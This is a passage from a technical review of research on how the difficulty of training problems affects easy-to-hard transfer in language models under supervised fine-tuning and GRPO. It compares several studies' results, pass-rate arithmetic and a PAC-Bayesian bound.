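The fix makes the results usable, but it may also have made the style of the solutions vary with the difficulty of the problems. The researchers don't describe replacing the solutions to problems that a model never solved, so those problems, most of which would be in the hardest bins, presumably kept their original solutions. The hard bins would then contain more of the text that had lowered scores in the first trials, and poor transfer from them could be an effect of style.

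In the easy bins, by contrast, Qwen2.5 14B would have solved most of the problems itself, so it was training largely on text it could already produce. Such text has a low loss and changes the model very little. A small gain on harder problems might then be due more to the training solutions than to the training problems.

The trouble with MATH also raises the question of whether GSM8K's short, human-written solutions suited the Qwen models better than the Llama models. That would help to explain why only the Qwen models improved. Kordi and colleagues do not report trying rewritten solutions on GSM8K, so this is a guess.

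The evaluation also cut off every response after 256 tokens, which is enough for a short arithmetic solution but often too little for a level 5 competition problem. A response cut off before the answer would normally be marked wrong, even if the reasoning up to that point was correct.

This limit could distort the results in either direction. If an untuned model tends to write long explanations, fine-tuning on short solutions could raise its score just by making its answers fit. If fine-tuning on hard problems encourages longer solutions, the model could lose marks on problems it can solve. The limit matters most for MATH and GSM8K, where models must write out their working, and much less for questions answered with a single letter. Reporting the share of unfinished answers before and after training would show how serious the effect was.

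### Later evidence on the training method

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication as of October 2026. Some newer studies suggest that the weak easy-to-hard transfer may result partly from plain supervised fine-tuning, the only training method Kordi and colleagues used.

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on easier instances of procedures, such as plans with few steps, and tested them on harder ones. Every method tested except plain SFT improved performance on the hard instances, and GRPO generalised best. The difficulty of these tasks comes from the number of steps in a known procedure, so they are a more favourable case for transfer than exam questions. Even so, plain SFT's failure fits what Kordi and colleagues found.

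*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) also based difficulty on a model's results, and it found strong easy-to-hard transfer. It divided tasks into easy and hard by how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did over eight attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reinforcement learning on the easy tasks alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the hard ones by 60.1 points. Much of that gain probably came from learning how to use the shop, which every task requires. ARC and MMLU-Pro questions have no comparable shared skill to learn. Still, the result shows that strong transfer is possible when tasks are ranked by model performance.

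## Reinforcement learning on easy or hard problems

In supervised fine-tuning, every question comes with an answer to imitate, so even a question far beyond the model's ability changes the model. In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, the model learns only from its own attempts, so it learns almost nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. The best training difficulty therefore depends on how often the model already succeeds.

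### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO samples a group of answers to each training question, often eight, and converts each answer's reward of 1 or 0 into an advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. Most versions also penalize drifting too far from the original model. The model then writes new answers to the next question.

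If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and only the penalty can change the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in all 512 attempts or in none. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

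If p is the model's pass rate on a question and its attempts are independent, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers is

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |

By the formula, 57% of groups are mixed whether the pass rate is 0.9 or 0.1. Easy and hard questions differ over the course of training because pass rates tend to rise. A pass rate that starts at 0.9 soon reaches 0.99, where only 8% of groups are mixed, while one that starts at 0.1 has to pass through 0.5, where nearly all groups are mixed. A hard question can therefore stay useful for longer, provided the model sometimes solves it at the start. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports roughly this pattern in GRPO training. Updates from easy questions faded quickly, while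 progress on hard ones depended on rare successes.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare successes more weight. A right answer then has an advantage of 1 if half the group's answers are right, but about 2.6 if it is the only right answer out of eight. The extra weight is helpful if the model has found a good method, but harmful if it made a lucky guess.

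### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which problems to train on when the budget covers only 10% of a pool. They used GSM8K and Tracking Shuffled Objects, a BBH task about following seven objects through a series of swaps. Each untuned model attempted every GSM8K problem five times and every object problem ten times. The researchers then selected the 10% of problems with the lowest success rate, the 10% with the highest, 10% from around the median, or a random 10%. They trained a model on each selection for 1,000 steps, with one problem per step.

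The table shows the gain in test accuracy over the untuned model, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |
| Objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
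| Objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Objects, Phi-4 (14B) | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of examples gave the best results in all seven comparisons. In their abstract, Pikus and colleagues report gains of up to 47% for hard examples and 3–15% for easy ones. The 47% figure is hard to trace, since the largest gain in their tables is 40.3 points. The 3–15% range fits the GSM8K results for Qwen3 and Phi-4, but not the GSM8K results for Llama or the results on the object task.

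On GSM8K, the hardest tenth of the problems beat a random tenth by less than five points for every model, so most of the benefit came from avoiding a set of only easy problems. Ranking problems by failure rate also requires knowing their answers, which a developer short of labels, as in the situation the study describes, would not have for the whole pool.

The mixed-group formula accounts for much of the gap between hard and easy data. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest GSM8K problems, 34% of the steps had a mixed group, compared with 4% for the easiest problems. Training on the hardest problems therefore gave about 340 useful updates, compared with about 37 for the easiest. Across all the models and selections, the share of steps with a mixed group explained about two-thirds of the variation in gains. Training on easy problems may have worked badly mostly because it produced so few useful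 updates, and the study can't show how well easy problems transfer per useful update.

Some of the gains may also come from learning to give answers of the right length and format, rather than from better mathematics. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points on GSM8K, so it started at 61% or lower, which is surprisingly low for a recent model of its size on grade-school arithmetic. If many of its early failures came from answers that were too long or in the wrong format, the "hardest" problems would be the ones where it made those mistakes, and training would correct them. Llama gained 36.5 points from even the easiest tenth of the problems, which would be consistent with this explanation.

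Pikus and colleagues do not break down their results by test difficulty, so the gains could be on easy questions, hard ones or both. Their only separate test at a different difficulty was the 15-question AIME 2025 exam. Training on the hardest tenth of the data raised the score by one question, and no other selection raised it. Training on the middle tenth lowered the score by one question.

### Small models that did better without hard problems

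Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used four subjects from MATH. After brief SFT, they trained each model with GRPO either on all five difficulty levels or only on levels 1 to 3, which make up about 45% of the data.

The next table shows average accuracy across the four subjects, in percent. Yadav and colleagues report some of these averages in their text, and the rest can be calculated from their scores for each subject.

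| Test level | 1.5B, trained on 1–3 | 1.5B, trained on all | 3B, trained on 1–3 | 3B, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 75.8 |
| 2 | 46.2 | 47.6 | 56.9 | 61.7 |
| 3 | 43.3 | 41.6 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 14.9 | 12.5 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

The 1.5B model did better on Level 4 and 5 problems when its GRPO training excluded them. On the whole test set, it scored 38.4% after training on only easy problems and 36.6% after training on all problems. The 0.5B model scored 21.5% and 18.7%, respectively, while the 3B model's scores were nearly the same, at 46.9% and 47.0%.

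The 3B model's results at individual levels are less reliable. Its advantage on Level 4 after easy-only training comes entirely from algebra, where it scored 63.6%, against 51.6% after full training. Full training was slightly ahead in the other three subjects. The gap on Level 1 is only about 6 of the 242 test questions, but it appears as five points because the average gives small subjects as much weight as large ones. The 1.5B model's advantage on Level 4 is more convincing, at about 22 of 661 questions.

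Easy-only training also had fewer steps, which might have helped by itself. To check, Yadav and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on a random sample of all levels that was the same size as the easy set. The model trained on this sample did even worse than the one trained on the full data, so shorter training doesn't explain the result. They did not run this control for the 3B model, so its better scores on Levels 1 and 2 after full training might come from the hard problems or just from the extra steps.

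Yadav and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity for the hardest problems, which then contribute only noise. The reward scheme may also be part of the reason. A readable wrong answer to a Level 5 problem scored −2.3 and an unreadable one −6, so rewards could differ within a group of answers to the same problem even if all the answers were wrong. If three wrong answers are readable and one is not, the average is about −3.2, and GRPO makes the three readable answers more likely because they score above it. The researchers also offered larger rewards for solving harder problems, but they normalised rewards within each group, which would largely cancel the increase.

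Training on GSM8K worked even better for the two larger models. On the MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5B model scored 44.6% after GSM8K training and about 39% after either kind of MATH training. For the 3B model, the scores were 54.1% and about 51%. The 0.5B model did worse with GSM8K. The GSM8K runs also had a learning rate more than three times as high, two passes over the data instead of one, and a different reward, so the larger models' gains may not be due to easy-to-hard transfer.

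### Why both results can hold

The two studies use "easy" for problems with very different pass rates. For Pikus and colleagues, the easiest tenth consists of grade-school problems that a model of 4 billion parameters or more had solved nearly every time. Yadav and colleagues used the human-assigned MATH levels, and their 1.5B model solved only 43–65% of Level 1 to 3 problems even after training on them. At pass rates like these, most groups contain both right and wrong answers. At Level 5, where the model solved at most 15%, many groups would contain no right answer, especially with only four answers per group.

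Both studies are therefore consistent with GRPO working best on problems the model solves some of the time. The larger models solved the hardest GSM8K problems some of the time, as the smaller models did with MATH Levels 1 to 3. The studies also made different comparisons, since Pikus and colleagues compared hard data with easy data, while Yadav and colleagues never trained a model only on hard problems.

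*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tests this rule more directly. The researchers divided the MATH training problems according to each model's own results in eight attempts: easy if all eight were right, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO:

| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
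|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

For the two Qwen models, training on medium problems clearly worked better than training on easy or hard ones. It beat training on the full dataset by less than a point, and most or all of that lead comes from one more correct answer on a 30-question exam. The DeepSeek model's scores hardly changed, whichever set it trained on.

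On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-style problems, the 7B Qwen model scored 30.1% untuned, 38.1% after training on easy problems and 27.7% after training on hard ones. On the easier MATH500, it scored 68.8%, 74.2% and 67.2% respectively. Easy training therefore transferred well to harder problems, while training on problems that the model had failed eight times in a row slightly lowered its scores on both benchmarks.

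Hard problems did damage even though a group with no right answers should have no effect. The model would occasionally solve many of these problems during training, since at a 5% pass rate the chance of eight straight failures is only 66%. To test the effect of these occasional successes, the researchers trained the 1.5B model on copies of a single problem, repeating this for ten problems from each tier. In three of the ten hard-problem runs, the model never earned a reward and its MATH500 score stayed close to the original 64%. The other seven runs gave scores from 48.0% to 71.4%, compared with 65.0% to 68.6% for easy problems.

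In one harmful case, the model got a geometry problem right by writing only the number 40, with no reasoning. GRPO rewarded that, and within 58 steps the average answer had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46. MATH500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Other problems in the hard group had faulty answer keys. In one, the correct answer was the total cost of 14 days of pills, $574, but the key listed the cost for a single day, $41. Selecting problems by failure rate will also pick up labelling errors like this one.

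### Forgetting easy problems

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used pass@128 as well as average accuracy to measure progress. Pass@128 is the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts is right. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, pass@128 will almost always count it as solved, so it shows which problems the model can solve at all, rather than how reliably it solves them.

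They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different difficulty groups from MATH, ranked by the model's accuracy. The table shows pass@128 after 512 steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |

Easy training lowered the score on all three benchmarks. Hard training raised it on two, though the gain on MATH500 is a single problem. So the evidence that easy training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that hard training widens it. Hard training also had an advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues first removed any problem that the model still couldn't solve after training, leaving only hard problems already shown to be learnable.

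As hard-only training continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, the model solved more of the problems previously out of reach. But its average accuracy on MATH500 and its overall pass@128 both fell as it forgot how to solve easier problems. This is direct evidence that hard-to-easy transfer can become negative in reinforcement learning too.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same thing in an image classifier pretrained on far more examples of some classes than others. GRPO on the rare classes at first increased the number of images the classifier could label correctly within several tries. With longer training, its errors on the common classes increased until they cancelled this gain.

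These results help explain why hard data looks better in some studies than in others. Forgetting outweighs the new solutions on a benchmark full of problems the model can already solve, but there is little to forget on an unfamiliar task where the model starts near zero. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from experiments that also controlled the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were difficult but not out of reach.

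### When a good method breaks down on harder problems

Having many groups with mixed rewards does not guarantee easy-to-hard transfer. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles that give a function's code and an output, and ask for two different inputs that produce it. They discarded groups in which every answer had the same reward, so that each update provided a learning signal.

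In an invented example, a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, so an output digit of 3 must come from 3 or 8. A model can work backwards one digit at a time, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or it can guess whole strings and check them, which they call enumeration. Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as the strings get longer.

The model solved about 90% of the puzzles and used derivation in 85% of its answers when the functions were new but the outputs were the same length as in training. It still scored above 80% when the puzzles asked for three to six inputs. When the outputs were longer, or the functions changed the length of the string, it used derivation less than half the time, and in most failures it kept enumerating until it reached the token limit. Accuracy fell to 6% on the length-changing functions, but those functions break a pattern that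 held throughout training, so the drop reflects unfamiliarity as well as difficulty.

Pang and Wang then replaced half the training puzzles with ones that have a single solution. The new puzzles were not clearly harder and were less like the test puzzles, but the model used derivation nearly twice as often on the difficult tests, and its accuracy improved substantially. The method that training problems encourage can evidently matter more for easy-to-hard transfer than the problems' difficulty.

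### Getting a signal from very hard problems

One way to use harder problems is to sample more answers per problem. At a pass rate of 0.01, going from 8 to 16 answers raises the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers in a group from 0.08 to 0.15. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers on easy, medium and hard problems. When the model trained on hard problems, larger groups increased the share of test problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, but when it trained on easy problems, they reduced that share. Larger groups therefore seem to strengthen the effect that the training problems already have.

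Sampling more attempts does not always produce a correct answer. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) identified 595 problems on which a 7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts, and gave the model extra information during training. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) instead reformulates hard problems into versions that the model sometimes solves, and reports that up to 18.9% of the hard training problems became solvable, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. A reward model trained on easy problems, like the one Sun and colleagues used, can also separate better attempts from worse ones when every final answer is wrong.

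The simplest option is to train on easier problems first. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that this order let small models learn tasks they had initially failed. This schedule doesn't need strong easy-to-hard transfer. If easy training raises the pass rate on a hard problem from 0.01 to 0.1, the chance of a group containing both correct and incorrect answers rises from 0.08 to 0.57, and GRPO can learn from the hard problem directly. Dropping the easy problems at that point risks the forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues observed. *DARE* (2026) is designed to avoid this by favouring medium problems while keeping some easy and hard ones throughout training.

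## How the amount of training data changes which difficulty works best

With GRPO, the best training difficulty depends on how often the model already succeeds. In supervised fine-tuning, it also seems to depend on the number of training examples. Liu and colleagues came to this idea after an experiment in which no difficulty level was consistently best. They sorted three collections of problems by the length of the worked solution, cut each into equal thirds, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one third at a time. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

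| Training collection | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 problems) | MATH500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000 problems) | MATH500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000 problems) | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

For OpenR1-Math, medium problems clearly worked best. For OpenMath, easy problems worked best, but by only 1.6 points, or about eight of the 500 test problems. For OpenScience, training on the easy third and training on the medium third gave about the same score, and training on the hard third gave a score 12 points lower.

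The size of the training set can't by itself explain the results in this table, although Liu and colleagues argue that it explains many such disagreements. Each third of OpenMath has about 67,000 problems, compared with about 31,000 for OpenR1-Math. If larger training sets favour harder problems, the best-performing third of OpenMath should have been a harder one than that of OpenR1-Math, but it was an easier one. This may be because "easy" here means the third of each collection with the shortest solutions, so the easy third of OpenMath may have longer solutions than the easy third of OpenR1-Math.

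The researchers got better evidence by training on samples of different sizes from a single collection, OpenR1-Math. They left out either the 10% of examples with the longest solutions or the 10% with the shortest. Leaving out the longest solutions improved accuracy on MATH500 when the samples were small but lowered it when they were large. With large samples, leaving out the shortest solutions improved accuracy.

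### Seven solution lengths and eight training sizes

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues divided 3.2 million OpenMath problems into seven ranges of solution length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range they drew training sets of eight sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of the 56 sets. They scored each fine-tuned model by its average accuracy on MATH500, the 2024 AIME exam and Minerva Math, minus the untuned model's average.

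For a training set of a given size, the gain rose with solution length, peaked, and then fell. The peak moved towards longer solutions as the training set grew. Adding examples of a given length increased the gain until it levelled off, which happened sooner for short solutions. The 7B model benefited from a wider range of lengths than the 1.5B model did. In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues explain that easier examples often work better when data is limited because the model can learn them reliably. The bins that Kordi and colleagues used were about the size of the smallest training set in this grid or much smaller.

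The grid gives each combination a single score, averaged over easy and hard test questions, so it doesn't show how well training at one difficulty transfers to tests at another. The best training difficulty therefore depends on the mix of tests, and easier tests would presumably favour easier training data.

The number of examples also determined the number of training updates. The researchers made one pass over each training set in batches of 64, so 1,000 examples gave about 16 updates and 128,000 gave 2,000. Hard data may therefore have seemed to need more examples partly because it needed more updates, which a few extra passes over a small set could provide.

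Equal numbers of examples can also contain very different amounts of text. A thousand solutions from the longest range contain at least 16 million tokens, while a thousand from the shortest contain less than one million. A developer limited by computing time could train on at least 16 times as many short solutions for the same number of tokens, and easy data would look considerably better in that comparison than it does in the grid.

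Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other measures of difficulty. One was the untuned 1.5B model's loss on the reference solution. With little data, examples with losses between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best, which is a typical probability of about 50% per token. With more data, the best range was 1.2 to 1.4, or about 27% per token. The other measure was the failure rate of a 72-billion-parameter model, split into four groups. With little data, the best group had failure rates below 25%. With more data, it was the group between 25% and 50%.

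These results support the claim that more data favours harder examples. They give weaker support to the claim that performance peaks at intermediate difficulty, because the easiest of the four groups, with failure rates below 25%, worked best for small training sets. Four groups may be too few to locate a peak among fairly easy problems.

The same two trends appeared when the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on OpenMath, and when they trained the 1.5B Qwen model on OpenScience and tested it on MMLU and graduate-level science questions. The pattern therefore extends beyond one model family and beyond mathematics, although all the models tested had 7 billion parameters or fewer.

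### Long solutions can do damage of their own

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, found a similar dependence on data size without sorting problems by difficulty. They fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models on 8,000 to 220,000 mathematics problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that checks and revises its work. They averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

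After 8,000 examples, every model was less accurate than before fine-tuning. Gemma-3-1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. The 14B model was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 examples, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to slightly exceed its own. The smallest models never regained their original accuracy. With all 220,000 examples, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B scored 15%, down from 24%.

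This fits the claim that hard data needs larger training sets and stronger models, but Luo and colleagues explain it differently. They think the models quickly learn to write long, self-questioning solutions, well before they learn to reason accurately at that length. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen answers that included this kind of reflection had risen from under 5% to about 75%. Longer answers also have more steps that can go wrong. If each step is correct 99% of the time and the model never catches a mistake, a 10-step solution is right 90% of the time and a 100-step solution only 37%.

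After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 8,000 long solutions to competition-style problems, its accuracy on simple arithmetic dropped by 30%, and its average answer grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The test used 400 expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which require no special knowledge. The style of the solutions, rather than the difficulty of the problems, may have caused the drop.

The grid has the same ambiguity because it measures difficulty by solution length. Sorting by failure rate doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the problems that the 72-billion-parameter model failed more often also had longer solutions. A cleaner test would train one model on hard problems with short solutions and another on easy problems with long ones.

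Model size also matters in other comparisons of long and short solutions. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored over 10 points lower on MATH and AMC problems after training on long solutions than after training on short ones. The 32-billion-parameter version scored about 15 points higher after training on long solutions, averaged over several mathematics tests.

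A large model can benefit from long solutions even when there are very few of them. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on sets of 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on the 2024 AIME exam. The untuned model solved about 10% of the questions they classed as medium. Training on the 1,000 longest solutions, or on a random 1,000, raised this to about 90%, while training on the 1,000 shortest gave lower accuracy. On questions they classed as hard, each doubling of the number of examples added about the same number of percentage points, until accuracy levelled off near 65%.

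These results seem to conflict with the grid, where short solutions should do best at 1,000 examples. The obvious explanation is the much stronger base model. But the 32B model also trained for five passes in batches of 32, or about 156 updates instead of 16, and the extra training may account for some of the difference. The exam also has only 30 questions, so each difficulty class is small.

### Arithmetic problems with a known number of steps

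To control difficulty more closely, Liu and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of artificial arithmetic word problems that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models*. In one problem, each travel backpack holds 7 calculators, and each multi-day pack holds 8 times as many. The number of hole punchers in a rucksack is 22 times the sum of those two numbers. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. So 8 × 7 = 56 becomes 10, the sum is 7 + 10 = 17, and 22 × 17 = 374 becomes 6. The problem also includes three irrelevant facts.

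The generator counts this as four operations: reading the starting value, two multiplications and an addition. A 14-operation problem has the same format and the same kinds of steps, but more of them. The solutions contain no self-questioning, so a change in writing style can't be mistaken for a change in difficulty, as it might be with OpenMath.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 2,000 problems at each level from 2 to 8 operations to teach it the format. They then fine-tuned the resulting base model for three passes on problems that all had the same number of operations. They tested each fine-tuned model on 50 problems at every level from 2 to 20 operations and compared it with the base model. The breakdown by test difficulty covers training sets of 5,000 or 10,000 problems with 6, 10 or 14 operations.

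Training on relatively easy problems improved scores on easy test problems but lowered them on harder ones, and the average score fell. Training on very hard problems with too little data lowered scores at every difficulty level, including that of the training problems. With more data, training on harder problems began to improve scores on harder test problems, while training on easy problems still gave only limited gains.

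This is the clearest controlled evidence that transfer is asymmetric. The easy and very hard training sets came from the same generator and had the same format and number of examples, and the base model was tested at every level for comparison. When data was scarce, transfer was negative in both directions, but the easy-trained model had at least learned to solve easy problems. The model trained on very hard problems had learned nothing useful even about those, so it had nothing to transfer to easier ones.

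Liu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two gaps. The generalization gap is the loss of performance on new problems from the same distribution as the training set. The extrapolation gap is the further loss from moving to a test set with a different distribution. Easy training leaves a small generalization gap and a large extrapolation gap, while hard training with little data leaves a large generalization gap and a small extrapolation gap. More data mainly shrinks the generalization gap, so it helps hard training more than easy training.

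The model trained on very hard problems fitted them without learning a method that worked on new ones, and it forgot some of what it could do before. Stopping training too early doesn't explain this, because the reported training loss had converged in every experiment.

The researchers tested each level on only 50 problems, although they averaged all their results over three random seeds. A score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points in a single run, and averaging three runs can reduce the part due to the choice of test problems to about 4 points at best. The uniform losses after very hard training are therefore more convincing than any single point on the curves. The 10- and 14-operation problems were also outside the range that the base model had already practised, while the 6-operation problems were within it, so the harder problems were unfamiliar as well as longer.

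The wider grid of arithmetic experiments showed the same trends as the OpenMath grid. Average performance peaked at an intermediate number of operations, and the peak shifted toward more operations with more data. It also shifted that way when the base model had been trained on up to eight operations instead of six. The choice of test levels affects where the peak is. Of the 19 levels, 12 are harder than anything the stronger base model had been trained on, so the average gives more weight to improvement on hard problems than on easy ones.

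### A narrow training set or an easy one

Training on easy problems may have hurt performance on harder ones because the training set was so narrow. A model trained for three passes on only six-operation solutions could learn to stop after about six steps, and would then get longer problems wrong even if it could still do each step correctly. Liu and colleagues don't test this, but the earlier work with iGSM suggests that training on a wide range of easy problems can transfer very well to harder ones.

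Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with 20 to 23. They trained other models on up to 21 operations and tested them on 28 to 32. Both groups solved most of the test problems, with accuracy falling to about 80% on the hardest. Easy problems made up much of the training data. In one example of a sampling rule, the researchers draw two random numbers and use the smaller as the number of operations. With a maximum of 15, over half the problems then have five operations or fewer.

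They also had a practically unlimited supply of problems, so coverage is not the only difference from the later experiment. A direct comparison would involve fine-tuning one model on 5,000 problems with exactly six operations and another on 5,000 problems with two to six. If the second model kept its performance on harder problems, the cause of the first model's decline would be the narrow range of its training problems rather than their low difficulty.

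*Rethinking Data Selection* gives another reason to be wary of narrow training sets. It compares ways of choosing fine-tuning data for Llama-3-8B and OLMo2-7B on text-generation tasks. Choosing examples by difficulty always did worse than choosing them at random, apparently because the difficult examples covered too little of the range of possible inputs. A method designed to cover that range did at least as well as random selection. Each training set in the main grid comes from a single range of solution lengths, so even the best cell might score below a training set of the same size that mixes lengths.

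How much fine-tuning changes the model also matters. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a variant of SFT, gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability and less to unlikely ones. On the iGSM problems, it was less sensitive to training difficulty than plain SFT and did better when the problems were too hard for the amount of data, but plain SFT did better once there was enough data. However, the Dynamic Fine-Tuning runs used one-fifth the learning rate of plain SFT, which would also limit the damage from unsuitable training problems.

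### An upper bound on the test loss

Liu and colleagues support their account with a PAC-Bayesian bound. Bounds of this type limit a model's expected loss on new data by adding a penalty to its training loss, and the penalty grows with the distance that training has moved the model from its starting point. Their version also allows the test questions to come from a different distribution:

test loss ≤ training loss + C × √((KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)) + C × TV

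The training loss is the average loss on the n training examples. C is the largest possible loss, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, such as 0.05.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from the base model. The theory treats each model as a random draw from a distribution, since another training run would give slightly different parameters, and KL compares the two distributions. The square-root term shrinks as n grows, because a model that fits a large training set is less likely to fail on similar examples.

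The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of training and test questions differ. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of questions and answers. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no questions in common, and more training data doesn't change it.

Suppose that learning easy problems requires a KL of 100 and learning hard ones requires 1,000. These are invented numbers. With δ = 0.05, the square-root term, as a share of C, is:

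| Training problems | 1,000 examples | 128,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (KL = 100) | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Hard (KL = 1,000) | 0.72 | 0.06 |

Suppose the hard problems are more like the test, so their TV is 0.2 lower, and the training losses are equal. With 1,000 examples, the bound is lower for the easy set, because hard training adds 0.47 to the KL term and takes only 0.2 off the TV term. With 128,000 examples, hard training adds only 0.04 to the KL term and still takes 0.2 off the TV term, so the bound is lower for the hard set. This reproduces the shift towards harder data. A stronger base model might need a smaller change to fit hard problems, which would lower their KL, and the shift would then happen with fewer examples.

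### Why the bound cannot explain direction

The example works because it assumes that hard training data has a higher KL and a lower TV. Neither assumption follows from the bound, and the one about TV fails in the researchers' own arithmetic experiment.

The test problems in that experiment are spread evenly over 19 levels, while the training problems all come from one of them. The test distribution therefore puts 18/19 of its probability on problems that never occur in training, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 18/19, or about 0.95. This value is the same whether the training problems have 6, 10 or 14 operations, so the mismatch term can't favour harder training data.

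Training on more difficulty levels lowers TV. Training evenly on seven levels gives a TV of 1 − 7/19, or about 0.63, whether those are levels 2 to 8 or levels 14 to 20. The bound can therefore support mixing difficulties, but not choosing hard problems over easy ones.

TV is also symmetric, so swapping the training and test distributions doesn't change it. It is 1 between 6-operation and 14-operation problems, whichever set is used for training. It is still 1 between 6-operation and 7-operation problems, because those sets have no problems in common either. The mismatch term therefore can't explain a difference between easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy transfer, which in this bound must come from the training loss or KL. It also can't explain why transfer fades as the difficulty gap grows.

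The bound is too loose to predict much here. With a TV of 0.95 and 5,000 training examples, its right-hand side exceeds C even if the training loss and KL are both zero. No model can have a loss above C, so the bound rules nothing out. With 10,000 examples and zero training loss, the right-hand side is below C only if KL is below about 21.

Liu and colleagues don't report the KL divergence, which would be very hard to measure. The base model in their experiments is a single fixed set of parameters, and the divergence from one fixed point to anything else is infinite. To avoid this, they treat the base model as a random draw from the distribution of models that pretraining could have produced, but nobody can observe that distribution in practice.

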